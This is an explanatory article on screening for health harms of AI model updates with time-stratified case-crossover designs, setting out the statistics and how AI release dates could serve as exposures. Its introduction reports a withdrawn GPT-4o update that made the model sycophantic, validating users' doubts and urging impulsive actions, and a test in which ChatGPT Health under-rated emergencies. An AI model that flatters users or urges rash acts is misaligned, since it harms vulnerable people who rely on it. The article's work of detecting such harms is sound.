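# Screening for health harms of AI deployments with time-stratified case-crossover designs

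## What a case-crossover study is and why it might be used on AI systems

A case-crossover study is an epidemiological method for testing whether a brief exposure triggers a sudden health event. The analyst takes people who have had the event, such as a heart attack, and compares their exposure just before it with their own exposure at other times. If the exposure was more common just before the event, it may have helped to trigger the event. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure proposed the design in 1991, and researchers have since used it to study physical exertion, anger, air pollution, medicines and calls on car telephones. It could in principle also be used to screen AI systems, by routinely checking whether any kind of illness or injury became more common after a company changed a system that many people use.

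Such a screen would be useful because these systems reach many people and change quickly. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In May 2026 the company began moving all ChatGPT users to a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, though paying users could keep the old one for a while, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported. On 28 May it changed the new model's reply style, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Changes sometimes go wrong. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update in two days and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The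 company had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its checks before launch had missed the problem.

Nobody can say beforehand which illnesses a change like that would affect. Most of the worry so far concerns mental health, but OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and bad advice could harm almost any part of the body. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, a tool for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Gizmodo reported that the tool rated 52 percent of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. For impending respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised an evaluation within 24 to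 48 hours. A controlled test can't show whether any real patient was harmed, and OpenAI reports that later models are better at recognising when care is urgent. Still, if an update made such advice worse, the harm would appear among diabetic and respiratory admissions, and an analyst watching only for psychosis and suicide would miss it.

Hardly any data exist for comparing people's AI use with their medical records, which would be the obvious way to look for harm. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. The companies keep their usage data to themselves. Clinical notes are a poor substitute because they include only the AI use that staff happened to write down. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot"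 and "ChatGPT" and found 38 whose illness seemed to have worsened through chatbot use, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In January 2026, UCSF announced a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, one of the first of its kind (UCSF, 2026).

A case-crossover study gets around part of this gap because it needs data only on people who had the event. When the exposure is a change that reached all users on a known date (a case of what Parikh and colleagues call ambient exposure), the analyst can assign exposure by calendar date instead of relying on the missing usage records. However, this method also counts as exposed many people who never used the system.

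### Comparing people with themselves

Maclure's idea is easiest to see with two periods per person. The case period is the day or other short stretch in which the event happened, or just before it. The control period is a comparison stretch of the same length, from the same person's life, without the event. The analyst notes whether the exposure was present in each, which leaves four possibilities. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people:

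| | Exposed in control period | Not exposed in control period |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed in case period** | 110 | 60 |
| **Not exposed in case period** | 30 | 800 |

The estimate uses only the 60 people exposed in the case period alone and the 30 exposed in the control period alone. Their ratio, 60/30 = 2, is the matched odds ratio. The other 910 people had the same exposure in both periods, so they can't help explain why the event happened when it did. Adding thousands more people like them would leave the estimate at 2. A large study can therefore be less precise than its size suggests. Here the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 because it depends on only 90 of the 1,000 people.

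It takes a line of algebra to see why a person's fixed traits cancel. Take someone whose chance of having the event in a given short period is λ without the exposure and R × λ with it, so that R is the rate ratio, the event rate under exposure divided by the rate without it. Let *a* be the chance that this person is exposed in the later of the two periods only, and *b* the chance of exposure in the earlier one only. Now suppose the event happens in the later period. The chance of "exposed in the case period only" is then proportional to *a* × R × λ, and the chance of "exposed in the control period only" to *b* × λ. Divide the first by the second:

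(*a* × R × λ) / (*b* × λ) = R × *a*/*b*

λ no longer appears. If the exposure was equally likely to fall in either period, *a* equals *b* and only R remains, which is the quantity the analyst wants.

λ includes the effects of all of a person's lasting traits that make the event more or less likely, such as age, sex, genes or a long-standing illness. A man with heart disease may have a λ a hundred times that of a healthy 30-year-old woman, but each of them still adds to the two cells in the proportion R to 1. The analyst doesn't have to measure these traits or even know what they are. In *Core Concepts*, a review of such designs in drug research, Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) consider this the main advantage over studies that compare different people.

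Traits that change along with the exposure can still bias the result. Suppose a person who has not slept for three nights both talks to a chatbot more and is more prone to psychosis. The λ in the top line then comes mostly from sleepless days and the λ in the bottom line mostly from ordinary ones, so they no longer cancel. Psychiatrists at UCSF treated a woman who, after several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use, came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She was also taking prescribed stimulants. One of the psychiatrists, Karthik Sarma, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and he uses this example to explain why heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of illness rather than its cause. A case-crossover study of showers and mania in such patients would produce a high odds ratio even though the showers don't cause the mania.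 An update that reaches every user at once is less prone to this bias because its release date doesn't depend on any user's mental state, although another event may coincide with it.

### Exercise and heart attacks

The best-known early use of the design is *Triggering of acute myocardial infarction by heavy physical exertion* (1993), by Mittleman, Maclure and colleagues. They interviewed 1,228 patients, on average four days after a heart attack, about what they had done in the 26 hours before it and how often they usually exercised. Heavy exertion meant six or more metabolic equivalents, roughly six times the energy the body uses at rest. Of the patients, 4.4 percent reported such exertion in the hour before the heart attack. Compared with the patients' own control periods, the estimated relative risk in the hour after heavy exertion was 5.9, with a 95 percent interval from 4.6 to 7.7.

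In *A Formal Causal Interpretation of the Case-Crossover Design*, Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2021) simplify the actual analysis to fit a table with four cells. In their version, researchers record whether each patient exercised in the hour before the heart attack and in the same hour of the previous day. They then divide the number of patients who exercised only before the heart attack by the number who exercised only on the previous day.

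People who have just had a heart attack search for a reason, and may recall exertion just before it better than exertion the day before. Mittleman and colleagues checked the low frequency of exertion in the control periods against 218 people from the general population, which somewhat reduces this concern. Hallqvist, Möller and colleagues later found a relative risk of 6.1 among 699 patients in Stockholm (*Does heavy physical exertion trigger myocardial infarction?*). They also relied on interviews, so the agreement doesn't settle whether recall biased the results. A study based on the release date of an AI model would at least avoid this problem.

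The overall figure hides enormous differences between people:

| Usual exercise per week | Relative risk in the hour after heavy exertion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less than once | 107 | 67 to 171 |
| One or two times | 19.4 | 9.9 to 38.1 |
| Three or four times | 8.6 | 3.6 to 20.5 |
| Five times or more | 2.4 | 1.5 to 3.7 |

A fixed trait can't distort the comparison as it would between different people, but it can change the size of the effect, and an analyst can look for that by splitting the cases into groups. Columbia Public Health's *Case-Crossover Study Design* suggests doing so for people with high blood pressure. This matters for AI because an update might seriously harm a few people and not harm the rest. If, for example, it multiplied the event rate by ten in a group that normally accounts for 1 percent of cases, the rate ratio for the whole population would be 1.09, which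 is easy to overlook.

A high ratio can also occur with a small burden of illness. With a ratio of 5.9 and 4.4 percent of patients having exerted themselves, the standard formula for an attributable share gives 4.4 × (5.9 − 1)/5.9, so heavy exertion would account for about 3.7 percent of the heart attacks. Calculating the number of additional heart attacks per million people also requires figures on the population from which the cases came. Bots and colleagues advise particular caution when those figures come from an outside source.

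### The usual conditions

Shahn and colleagues list five conditions that epidemiologists usually cite before they read a case-crossover result as an effect:

- The outcome begins suddenly.
- The exposure is brief.
- There is no trend over time in the exposure.
- Nothing that changes during the study, and that the analyst has failed to measure, affects both exposure and outcome.
- The effect is the same size in everyone.

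Exertion and heart attack meet the first two conditions very well. Symptoms usually began during the activity, and the patient could say when. Chatbot use and mental illness meet them poorly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift toward delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. The first day of a delusion is hard to identify, and the date in the hospital record may fall well after it. A broken hip or a diabetic emergency is easier to date. Bots and colleagues add that a permanent change can still meet the brevity condition if its effect is short. Vaccination, for example, is permanent but makes the arm sore for only a few days.

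The third condition is the *a*/*b* in the algebra above. A harmless exposure that is twice as common in the later period as in the earlier one produces an odds ratio of 2. AI use has been growing fast enough to make this a practical concern. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, and fifteen months later the company reported more than a billion active users, though the two counts may not use the same definition. With growth like this, a study of personal use that always took its control period from before the event would find more exposure in the case period even if AI harmed no one. The time-stratified design is meant to correct for this by drawing control periods from a fixed block of the calendar on both sides of the event.

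Shahn and colleagues suggest that coffee might violate the fourth condition in the exercise study, because it might both encourage someone to exercise and raise their risk of a heart attack within the same hour. They think such confounders are probably weak in that study. They are much more critical of the fifth condition, which they call very strong and unlikely ever to hold exactly, and the table of exercise habits supports their view.

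### Signals and findings

The fifth condition is less of a problem for a screen, which mainly tests whether an exposure has any effect, than for a study that tries to measure a known harm. If the exposure has no effect, its effect is zero in everyone, so the condition holds automatically. Shahn and colleagues also identify a bias that arises when the causes of the event persist from one period to the next, as a blood clot may, but this bias too appears only when there is a real effect. They conclude that the design can be a good way to test whether there is an effect, but that its estimates of the effect's size call for extra caution.

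Even a clear positive result from a screen is only a signal, meaning an association strong enough to justify further study. Suppose that admissions for self-poisoning were 20 percent higher on days when a new model was in service than on comparable days. Before concluding that the model caused harm, the analyst would have to rule out other things that happened on those days, such as a celebrity's suicide or a change in how hospitals code admissions, and would want some evidence that the people admitted had used the model. A screen that covers hundreds of diagnoses will also produce some associations by chance.

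The Danish study sets a reasonable example of caution. Its 38 patients justify further investigation, but the researchers say they have not documented a direct causal link. They also think such entries have increased partly because staff have become more alert to chatbots.

Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no published case-crossover study of an AI deployment, though they would miss unpublished work inside a company. Parikh and colleagues come closest. They recommend natural experiments that use changes of model version, but their data describe who uses AI and for what. Practical experience with the design therefore comes from other fields, mainly from research on air pollution, where a whole city shares the exposure on the same day, much as users share a model.

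## How to choose control periods and compute the estimate

Air pollution researchers spent more than a decade working out which days to compare with the day of the event. Pollution has a small effect on any one person, and both pollution and illness vary with the season and the day of the week, so a badly chosen control day can easily produce a misleading estimate. In *Referent Selection Strategies in Case-Crossover Analyses of Air Pollution Exposure Data*, Janes, Sheppard and Lumley (2004) reviewed 19 case-crossover studies of air pollution. Of these, 63 percent placed control days at a fixed distance on both sides of the event, and only 26 percent used the time-stratified design, which Janes and colleagues recommend. Ten years later, virtually all new studies used it, according to Armstrong, Gasparrini and Tobias in *Conditional Poisson models* (2014).

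### Before the event, around it or in a fixed block

The simplest control day is one before the event, such as the same weekday a week earlier, but the estimate is then biased if exposure is rising or falling over time. Suppose that 10 percent of people use a harmless app on the first Friday of a month, 11 percent on the second, and so on up to 14 percent on the fifth. With the first Friday as the control day, the odds ratio is about 1.11 for cases on the second Friday and about 1.47 for cases on the fifth, although the true value is 1. If use were falling, the estimate would be too low and could hide a real harm.

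Using a control day on each side of the event removes most of this error. For a case on the third Friday, when 12 percent use the app, app use on the two control days is 11 and 13 percent, which also averages 12 percent.

In a time-stratified design, the analyst divides the calendar into strata before looking at any events. Each stratum usually contains all the days in one calendar month that fall on the same weekday. A person who fell ill on Friday 9 May 2025 would have 2, 16, 23 and 30 May as control days, which match the case day on season and weekday. Someone who fell ill on 2 May would have only later control days, but this imbalance disappears over many cases. If events fall evenly on the five Fridays in the app example, average use is 12 percent on both case days and control days. If events also become more common during the month, the later Fridays supply more of the cases and some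 bias returns.

### When a control day may come after the event

Control days after the event are valid only if the event can't change the exposure on those days. A heart attack doesn't alter next week's weather, and one patient's admission doesn't alter which model a company serves its users. Janes and colleagues call such exposures exogenous.

When the exposure is a patient's own use of a chatbot, however, control days after the event can bias the estimate, because the event can change later use. Suppose that many patients each use a chatbot on half of all days, chosen at random, and that it does them no harm. Each is admitted to a psychiatric ward and has no phone there the following week. An analyst who compares the day of admission with the same weekday one week before and one week after would get an odds ratio of about 2.7, because the admission prevents use on the later control day.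 A study of personal use therefore has to take its control days from before the event. This exposes it to the bias from growing use, which the analyst has to correct in some other way.

Death raises a further difficulty because the person is no longer at risk on control days after the death. William Navidi argued in 1998 that this doesn't matter for air pollution, since pollution levels are known whether or not the person survived. Lumley and Levy (1999), in *Bias in the Case-Crossover Design*, found the argument plausible but not quite compelling, so they calculated the error. It is proportional to the chance of dying on any given day, which is tiny, and using the later days avoids the much larger bias from a trend in exposure.

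An AI update could still fail the test if the company withdrew it because injuries had risen. The exposed period would then end just after a run of days with many injuries. Even if that run arose by chance, it would make the exposed days look more dangerous than they were.

### The conditional likelihood

Once the strata are fixed, the estimate comes from conditional logistic regression, a standard method for matched data. It needs these symbols:

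- *i* numbers the cases, from 1 to *n*.
- *t*ᵢ is the day on which case *i* had the event.
- *S*ᵢ is the stratum that contains that day, so it includes the case day and all its control days.
- *x*(*t*) is the exposure on day *t*, for example 1 if the new model was in service and 0 if it wasn't.
- *b* is the quantity to estimate, the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, so that exp(*b*) is the rate ratio R.

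With λᵢ again standing for the person's chance of the event on an unexposed day, the chance on any day *t* is λᵢ × exp(*b* × *x*(*t*)). Given that exactly one event fell in the stratum, the chance that it fell on day *t*ᵢ is the chance for that day divided by the sum of the chances for every day in the stratum. λᵢ cancels as it did with two periods, which leaves the contribution of case *i*:

exp(*b* × *x*(*t*ᵢ)) / Σ exp(*b* × *x*(*s*)), where the sum runs over all days *s* in *S*ᵢ

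The conditional likelihood is the product of these contributions over all *n* cases, and the software searches for the value of *b* that makes it largest.

A stratum might contain four Fridays, with the new model in service on one of them. If the rate ratio is 2, the four days have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, so an event has a two in five chance of falling on the exposed Friday. An analyst who found 200 of 500 events on that Friday would estimate a rate ratio of 2. With one control day per case, the formula gives the same estimate as the four-cell table, which is the number of cases exposed only on the event day divided by the number exposed only on the control day.

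If all four Fridays have the same exposure, the contribution is 1/4 whatever the value of *b*, so the stratum adds nothing to the estimate. An update released on the first of a month and never withdrawn would therefore leave no informative strata under the usual weekday-and-month scheme.

The analyst can add terms inside each exponential for other things that vary from day to day, such as temperature or public holidays. The formula assumes that λᵢ stays constant within the stratum. Englert, Ebelt and Chang (2024) point out in *Estimating Heterogeneous Exposure Effects in the Case-Crossover Design using BART* that it also assumes that the cases are independent and that the event is so rare that nobody has it twice in one stratum. They extended the method so that *b* can differ between people. In their study of heat waves and emergency visits by Californians with Alzheimer's disease, they used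 software that searches for the combinations of age, sex and other illnesses that change the effect. This could help detect harm from an AI update that affects only a small group, provided that the hospital record contains the traits that define the group.

### Overlap bias

Lumley and Levy found a problem with the popular symmetric scheme while planning a study of air pollution and cardiac arrest in Seattle. In their simulations, choosing control days close to the event removed the large errors caused by season and trend but left a smaller error, which they traced to the likelihood.

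Suppose an analyst uses one control week on each side of the event. Someone who falls ill in week 2 gets the set of weeks 1, 2 and 3, and someone who falls ill in week 3 gets weeks 2, 3 and 4. If the set is weeks 1, 2 and 3, the event must have fallen in week 2, because a person who fell ill in any other week would have a different set. The true conditional probability of the case week is therefore 1 whatever *b* is, so it contains no information about *b*. The conditional likelihood used by the software treats the event as if it could have fallen in any of the three weeks. The software will still produce an estimate, but the function it maximises is not the likelihood of the data.

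In an invented example, an exposure that everyone shares doubles the event rate, from exactly 100 events in each unexposed week to exactly 200 in each exposed week. The study lasts eight weeks, and the fixed strata are weeks 1 to 4 and weeks 5 to 8.

| Exposed weeks | Estimate with one control week on each side | Estimate with fixed strata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
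| 3 and 5 | 2.26 | 2.00 |

When weeks 3 and 4 are exposed, 600 people have both exposed and unexposed weeks in their sets, and 400 of them fell ill in an exposed week. At the true rate ratio of 2, the symmetric scheme's formula predicts 420, which is half of the 200 events in weeks 2 and 5 plus four fifths of the 400 events in weeks 3 and 4. The software lowers the ratio to 1.69 to bring the prediction down to 400. With fixed strata, everyone who falls ill in weeks 1 to 4 has the same set of weeks. The formula then predicts the correct share of events in exposed weeks at the true rate ratio, so the estimate is correct.

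Janes, Sheppard and Lumley (2004) prove in *Overlap Bias in the Case-Crossover Design, With Application to Air Pollution Exposures* that this holds for any exposure series and any fixed strata. A correct likelihood also exists for sets of days centred on the event, but it uses every day in the study and brings back the seasonal differences that nearby control days were meant to remove.

The name "overlap bias" is slightly misleading, because overlap alone does not cause the bias. Navidi proposed using all the other days of the study as control days for every case. With the event day included, every case then has the same set of days, so there is no overlap bias even though the sets overlap completely. This scheme does not control for season, however. Control days taken only from before the event have overlap bias as well as a problem with trends.

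Lumley and Levy measured the bias by simulating 362 cardiac arrests with about six years of real pollution data. Their estimates of *b* were between about 2.5 and nearly 10 percent too high. In a direct comparison, the symmetric and stratified schemes had similar errors with two or four control days, because small studies have a bias of their own. Janes and colleagues also found that overlap bias is usually small, but they could not predict its size or direction without knowing the exposure series, and for some series it could exceed the effect itself. They warn that researchers who try several schemes and keep the one with the largest effect will make the bias worse.

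The main danger in a screen is a false signal of harm. When the true effect is zero, overlap bias arises only from events near the start or end of the data, which lack a control day on one side. Braeye and Hens (2020), in *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings*, tested this by giving 2,277 imaginary cases random dates over 14 years and comparing them with real Belgian weather. Control days one year before and after the event produced false effects, because every case in the first and last years lacked one of them. With control days 14 days away the error was small, and with time-stratified control days they saw none. An analyst who screens soon after an AI update has many events near the end of the data, so the stratified scheme is safer, even though the bias is often minor.

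### The same estimate from daily counts

When everyone shares the exposure, the analyst can get the same estimate without any individual records. Let *Y*(*t*) be the number of events on day *t*. A Poisson model, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a separate intercept *a*ₖ for each stratum *k*, takes this form:

log of the expected *Y*(*t*) = *a*ₖ + *b* × *x*(*t*)

The intercept represents the usual level of illness in that stratum. Given the total number of events in the stratum, each event falls on day *t* with probability exp(*a*ₖ + *b* × *x*(*t*)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all days in the stratum. The intercept cancels, as λᵢ did, leaving the contribution of one case to the conditional logistic likelihood. Multiplying over all events gives the same likelihood, and so the same estimate of *b*. Lu and Zeger (2006) conclude in *On the Equivalence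 of Case-Crossover and Time Series Methods in Environmental Epidemiology* that, with a common exposure, the case-crossover analysis is a special case of time series analysis.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three models using deaths and ozone in London from 2002 to 2006, with a separate stratum for each weekday in each month, 420 in all. Conditional logistic regression, an ordinary Poisson model with an intercept for each stratum, and a conditional Poisson model that doesn't estimate those intercepts gave identical results. Deaths rose by 0.34 percent (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.65) for each additional 10 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre. The conditional Poisson model is the easiest to run. The logistic model requires the analyst to expand the data first. For example, the four Sundays of January 2002 become 16 rows, because each Sunday serves once as the case day and three times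 as a control day.

This makes a screen of AI updates much more practical. A health agency could run it on a table of daily admissions by diagnosis, without giving anyone access to patient files. *Extreme heat and pediatric health in a warming world* (Kassem, Lavigne and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach for children in Ontario. It compared daily counts on very hot days with counts on the same weekday in the same month and the same small postal area, for 15 causes of hospital care. Admissions for asthma were 29 percent higher in extreme heat, while injuries fell. Total admissions and emergency visits showed no association, so a study of totals alone would have missed the harm.

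Individual records are still useful when exposure differs between people or when the analyst wants to split cases by personal traits. Rizzo, Dowling and colleagues (2026) used them in *Brevetoxins and emergency department visits among children* to study toxic algal blooms in Florida, assigning each child an exposure by date and ZIP code.

The equivalence also shows that when the exposure is shared, the analysis compares a population's count on some days with its count on others, so using each person as their own control offers less protection than it seems to. If the population at risk changes within a stratum, for example because tourists arrive, the count will change even if nobody's personal risk does. A Poisson model can adjust for the number of people at risk if the analyst knows it. Braeye and Hens cite critics who would replace the case-crossover method for shared exposures with more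 versatile time series models. Those models can be more precise, but they require the analyst to specify how the underlying risk changes over time.

### Overdispersion

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than that, which is called overdispersion. On the four Sundays of January 2002, London had 198, 204, 167 and 169 deaths. If the underlying rate was the same on all four days, the expected count for each is their mean, 184.5. Summing the squared differences from 184.5 and dividing by 184.5 gives 6.0. Dividing that by the three degrees of freedom gives 2.0, twice the variation the Poisson model predicts. With only four days, a ratio this high could arise by chance. Across the whole London series, Armstrong and colleagues estimated the ratio at 1.37 after allowing for ozone and temperature.

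The usual remedy is a quasi-Poisson model, which leaves the estimate unchanged and multiplies its standard error by the square root of this ratio. In London, this widened the confidence interval from (0.03%, 0.65%) to (−0.03%, 0.70%). The wider interval included zero, so the result was no longer statistically significant. Standard conditional logistic regression gives only the narrower interval.

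Perreault, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Case-crossover designs and overdispersion with application in air pollution epidemiology*, explain that the extra variation comes from events that affect everyone on the same day, whereas the standard analysis assumes that people fall ill independently. On a public holiday, for instance, people may put off going to hospital. When Perreault and colleagues simulated strong daily shocks of this kind, the standard method's 80 percent intervals contained the true effect far less than 80 percent of the time. A model with a separate random effect for each day came close to 80 percent, and it performed about as well as the standard one when there were no shocks.

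Overdispersion affects common diagnoses most. By Perreault and colleagues' variance formula, shocks that shift the daily rate by about 5 percent add only 2.5 percent to the variance of a diagnosis with 10 events a day. With 1,000 events a day, the variance is 3.5 times what the Poisson model predicts, and the correct interval is almost twice as wide as the Poisson interval. Quasi-Poisson estimates of overdispersion are unreliable when there are few events per stratum, but a screen has less need of them for rare diagnoses.

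Neither correction fully protects a study of an update that lasted three days, because a single outbreak or holiday on one of those days could produce most of the apparent effect. In a second simulation, Braeye and Hens kept the real dates of Belgian cases of Legionnaires' disease but shuffled the weather, so that any association had to be false, and they found too many significant results. Four dates accounted for 76 of the cases, and removing the strata that contained them reduced the false positives more than dividing the country into provinces did. An analyst of an AI update should at least check whether a signal remains after removing each exposed day in turn.

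Counts on neighbouring days can also be similar for unmeasured reasons. When Armstrong and colleagues allowed for this, the London estimate fell from 0.34 to 0.27 percent.

### How long a stratum should be

Less seasonal change occurs within a short stratum, but the stratum also has fewer control days. Janes and colleagues measured the resulting loss of statistical efficiency in simulated 100-day series that resembled particle pollution in Seattle. Compared with using all 100 days, strata of ten adjacent days kept about 70 percent of the efficiency, strata of five days 40 to 50 percent, and strata of two days only 10 to 25 percent. At 45 percent efficiency, a confidence interval is about one and a half times as wide as it would be with all 100 days.

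Much of this loss arises because pollution is similar from one day to the next. If the five days were unrelated, the stratum would keep about 80 percent. Days spaced a week apart are therefore better. The same should hold for an AI update that lasts several days, since most adjacent days would have the same model in service.

Perreault and colleagues compared 3, 7 and 11 control days, all on the same weekday in consecutive weeks. More control days narrowed the intervals around the estimates but increased the bias. When the underlying risk changed irregularly, only the strata with three control days seemed unaffected, and those with 11 did worst. This supports the usual weekday-and-month stratum, which has three or four control days.

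The strata don't have to follow calendar months. If an update was in service for a few days at the end of a month, monthly strata would compare those days only with earlier ones. Four- or five-week blocks with the update near the middle would supply control days before and after it. The analyst can use the release dates to choose such blocks, as long as they do so before looking at the health data.

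Even a well-chosen stratum can contain a trend in both exposure and illness. In another simulation, Braeye and Hens made the risk of Legionnaires' disease depend on the weather six days earlier, the season and a long-term trend. Weekday-and-month strata overestimated the effect of temperature because both temperature and illness changed with the season within a month. Symmetric control days, 14 days before and after the event, gave an estimate closer to the true effect, despite their overlap bias. Braeye and Hens stress that this ranking is specific to their data. They suggest using shorter strata, adding a seasonal term or analysing smaller areas. The seasonal term removed the bias in their simulation but made real effects harder to detect.

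Wang and Wang (2020), in *Insight into Bias in Time-Stratified Case-Crossover Studies*, argue that the design isn't suitable for controlling bias because monthly strata leave week-to-week trends uncontrolled. In data on heart attacks in Edmonton, they found that the same pollutants seemed harmful in one season and protective in another. But the "traditional" model they criticise is an ordinary logistic regression with one intercept for all cases. It ignores the matching between a case and its control days, so its failures are weak evidence against conditional logistic regression. Their concern about weekly changes is still partly right. An influenza wave can grow severalfold within a month, and if an AI update arrives near its peak, comparing Fridays with other Fridays in that month won't separate the effects of the update from those of the wave.

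## Which AI changes the design can study

Even well-chosen strata are useless if the exposure never changes within them. Before picking control days, an analyst therefore needs to know which people an AI change reached, when it reached them, and whether the company later reversed it.

### Ambient and personal exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow the distinction between ambient and personal exposure from air pollution research. Ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air, and personal exposure is the amount one person takes in, which depends on where they go and what they do. Ambient AI exposure comes from algorithms that affect people regardless of their choices. For example, an insurer's AI may decide the claim of someone who has never used a chatbot, and a triage algorithm may determine how long that person waits in an emergency department. Personal AI exposure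 is someone's own deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom.

Pollution differs between cities on the same day, so an outbreak or holiday in one city has limited influence on a study of many. Ambient AI exposure often doesn't vary this way. Parikh and colleagues call it non-local because a single model update can change exposure for millions of people wherever they live. The exposed dates are therefore easy to assign, but they are the same in every city, so one week with unusual health outcomes could distort the whole study.

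A chatbot update is partly an ambient exposure and partly an individual one, because the company decides which model answers on a given day, but only people who open the app are exposed to it. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57 percent of US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose and 17 percent used AI for health. A screen based on release dates treats the update as ambient, so its estimate applies to the whole population, including people who don't use the chatbot.

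### Where the dates come from

To study an ambient exposure, the analyst needs daily health counts and reliable dates for the changes. For chatbots, the dates come from companies' release notes and outage records. For an algorithm inside a hospital, the analyst would usually have to ask each hospital when it switched the system on.

Release notes are more reliable evidence of what changed than of when it changed. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its model release notes that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT on 27 June, but according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, the model was already gone on 26 June. On 6 June 2025, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. It gave the deployment date only as "less than a week ago". On 6 August 2026, it announced that free users would get a new default model "this week".

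Some changes become public only after they have taken effect. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at its "Extended" setting. The company corrected the error on 4 February and described it in an entry dated the same day. An analyst who compiled the calendar in January would have marked almost four weeks of altered service as normal. It is safer to record the earliest and latest possible date of each change for each group of users, and to check the notes again before running the analysis.

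Studying personal exposure requires much more data, because it needs a record of each patient's AI use on the case day and on every control day. Other fields sometimes have such records. *Night and evening shifts and risk of calling in sick* used daily payroll data to check for night or evening shifts in the two days before employees called in sick and before the control dates. The equivalent for AI would be usage logs linked to medical records. Asking people about their use is a weaker substitute because, as Parikh and colleagues note, respondents misestimate their own digital behaviour. They suggest checking survey answers against data that smartphones collect automatically.

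### How changes unfold over time

Four patterns cover most AI changes, and they differ in how many useful comparisons they leave within a stratum.

| Pattern | Dated example | Comparison within a stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary change | OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini on 6 June 2025, within a week of deploying it | Exposed days with unexposed days before and after |
| Lasting change | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 | Earlier days with later days, in one month only |
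| Staggered change | GPT-6 began reaching paying users on 7 October 2026 and free users on 8 October | As for a lasting change, but on a different date for each group |
| Gradual adoption | People asking ChatGPT health questions rose from over 230 million a week in January 2026 to over 300 million in July | Days with almost identical exposure |

A staggered change helps only if the health data show which group each patient is in. Hospital records don't show whether a patient pays for ChatGPT, so the analyst couldn't use the gap between paying and free users' access to GPT-6 even if it were longer than one day. They do show which hospital treated the patient. Suppose ten hospitals switch on the same triage tool in ten different months. The analyst can make separate strata for each hospital, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest for studies of several cities. A holiday would then distort one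 hospital's comparison instead of all ten. Each hospital would still contribute only in the month of its own switch, and its unexposed days would always come before its exposed days. Comparing hospitals that have the tool with hospitals that don't requires a different design.

The design is least suited to studying gradual adoption. The growth in health questions is about 1 percent a week. If 20 percent of a population asked such questions on the first Friday of a month, about 20.8 percent would do so on the fifth Friday. Even if asking them doubled a person's risk of some illness, the population's rate would rise by only about 0.7 percent over the month, and the design could not distinguish that from any other slow rise in the illness.

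### Why a constant exposure cancels

A lasting change leaves so few comparisons because, as with the four Fridays that all had the same exposure, a stratum without any variation adds nothing to the conditional likelihood. This holds for any number of days *m* and any constant exposure *c*, since the contribution of one case is:

exp(*b* × *c*) / (*m* × exp(*b* × *c*)) = 1/*m*

The exposure term appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and *b* drops out. A value of *b* that implies a tenfold risk therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that implies no change in risk.

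The same algebra shows how much a stratum contributes when its exposure does vary. Let *e* of its *m* days be exposed, and let R be the rate ratio. The chance that an event in the stratum falls on an exposed day is:

*p* = *e* × R / (*e* × R + *m* − *e*)

Each event adds *p* × (1 − *p*) to the statistical information about *b*, and the standard error of *b* is 1 divided by the square root of the total. If there is no true effect and one Friday out of four is exposed, *p* is 1/4 and each event adds 3/16. With two exposed Fridays, each event adds 1/4, which is the maximum. A thousand events would give a standard error of 0.073 in the first case and 0.063 in the second, so the standard error for a change that lasts a single day is only about 15% above the minimum. If none or all of the four Fridays are exposed, *p* is 0 or 1 and the event adds no information.

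Habitual use causes the same problem in studies of personal use. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day is exposed in every period, so they add no information to the estimate, however ill the chatbot makes them. Exposures that rarely change can also make estimates unreliable. Doerken, Mockenhaupt and colleagues (2016), in *The case-crossover design via penalized regression*, tried to sort 30 groups of drugs by risk using data from 351 patients with rare, severe skin reactions. When very few patients differed in exposure between the two periods, the standard model could give absurdly large or small estimates. Judged against an earlier study with separate controls, it sorted 17 of the 30 groups correctly, while the best of the methods that pull extreme estimates towards zero sorted 22.

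Long spells of use can also bias the estimate among people who do contribute. Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug for 60 days or more, with a true rate ratio of 4.0. Conditional logistic regression gave odds ratios as high as 7.8. With several control periods, the method assumes that a person's exposed periods could have fallen in any order, but continuous use makes them consecutive. The Mantel-Haenszel method, an older way of combining matched comparisons, could remove this bias. A study of people who take up a chatbot and use it daily for months would need the same precaution.

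### The case of ChatGPT Health

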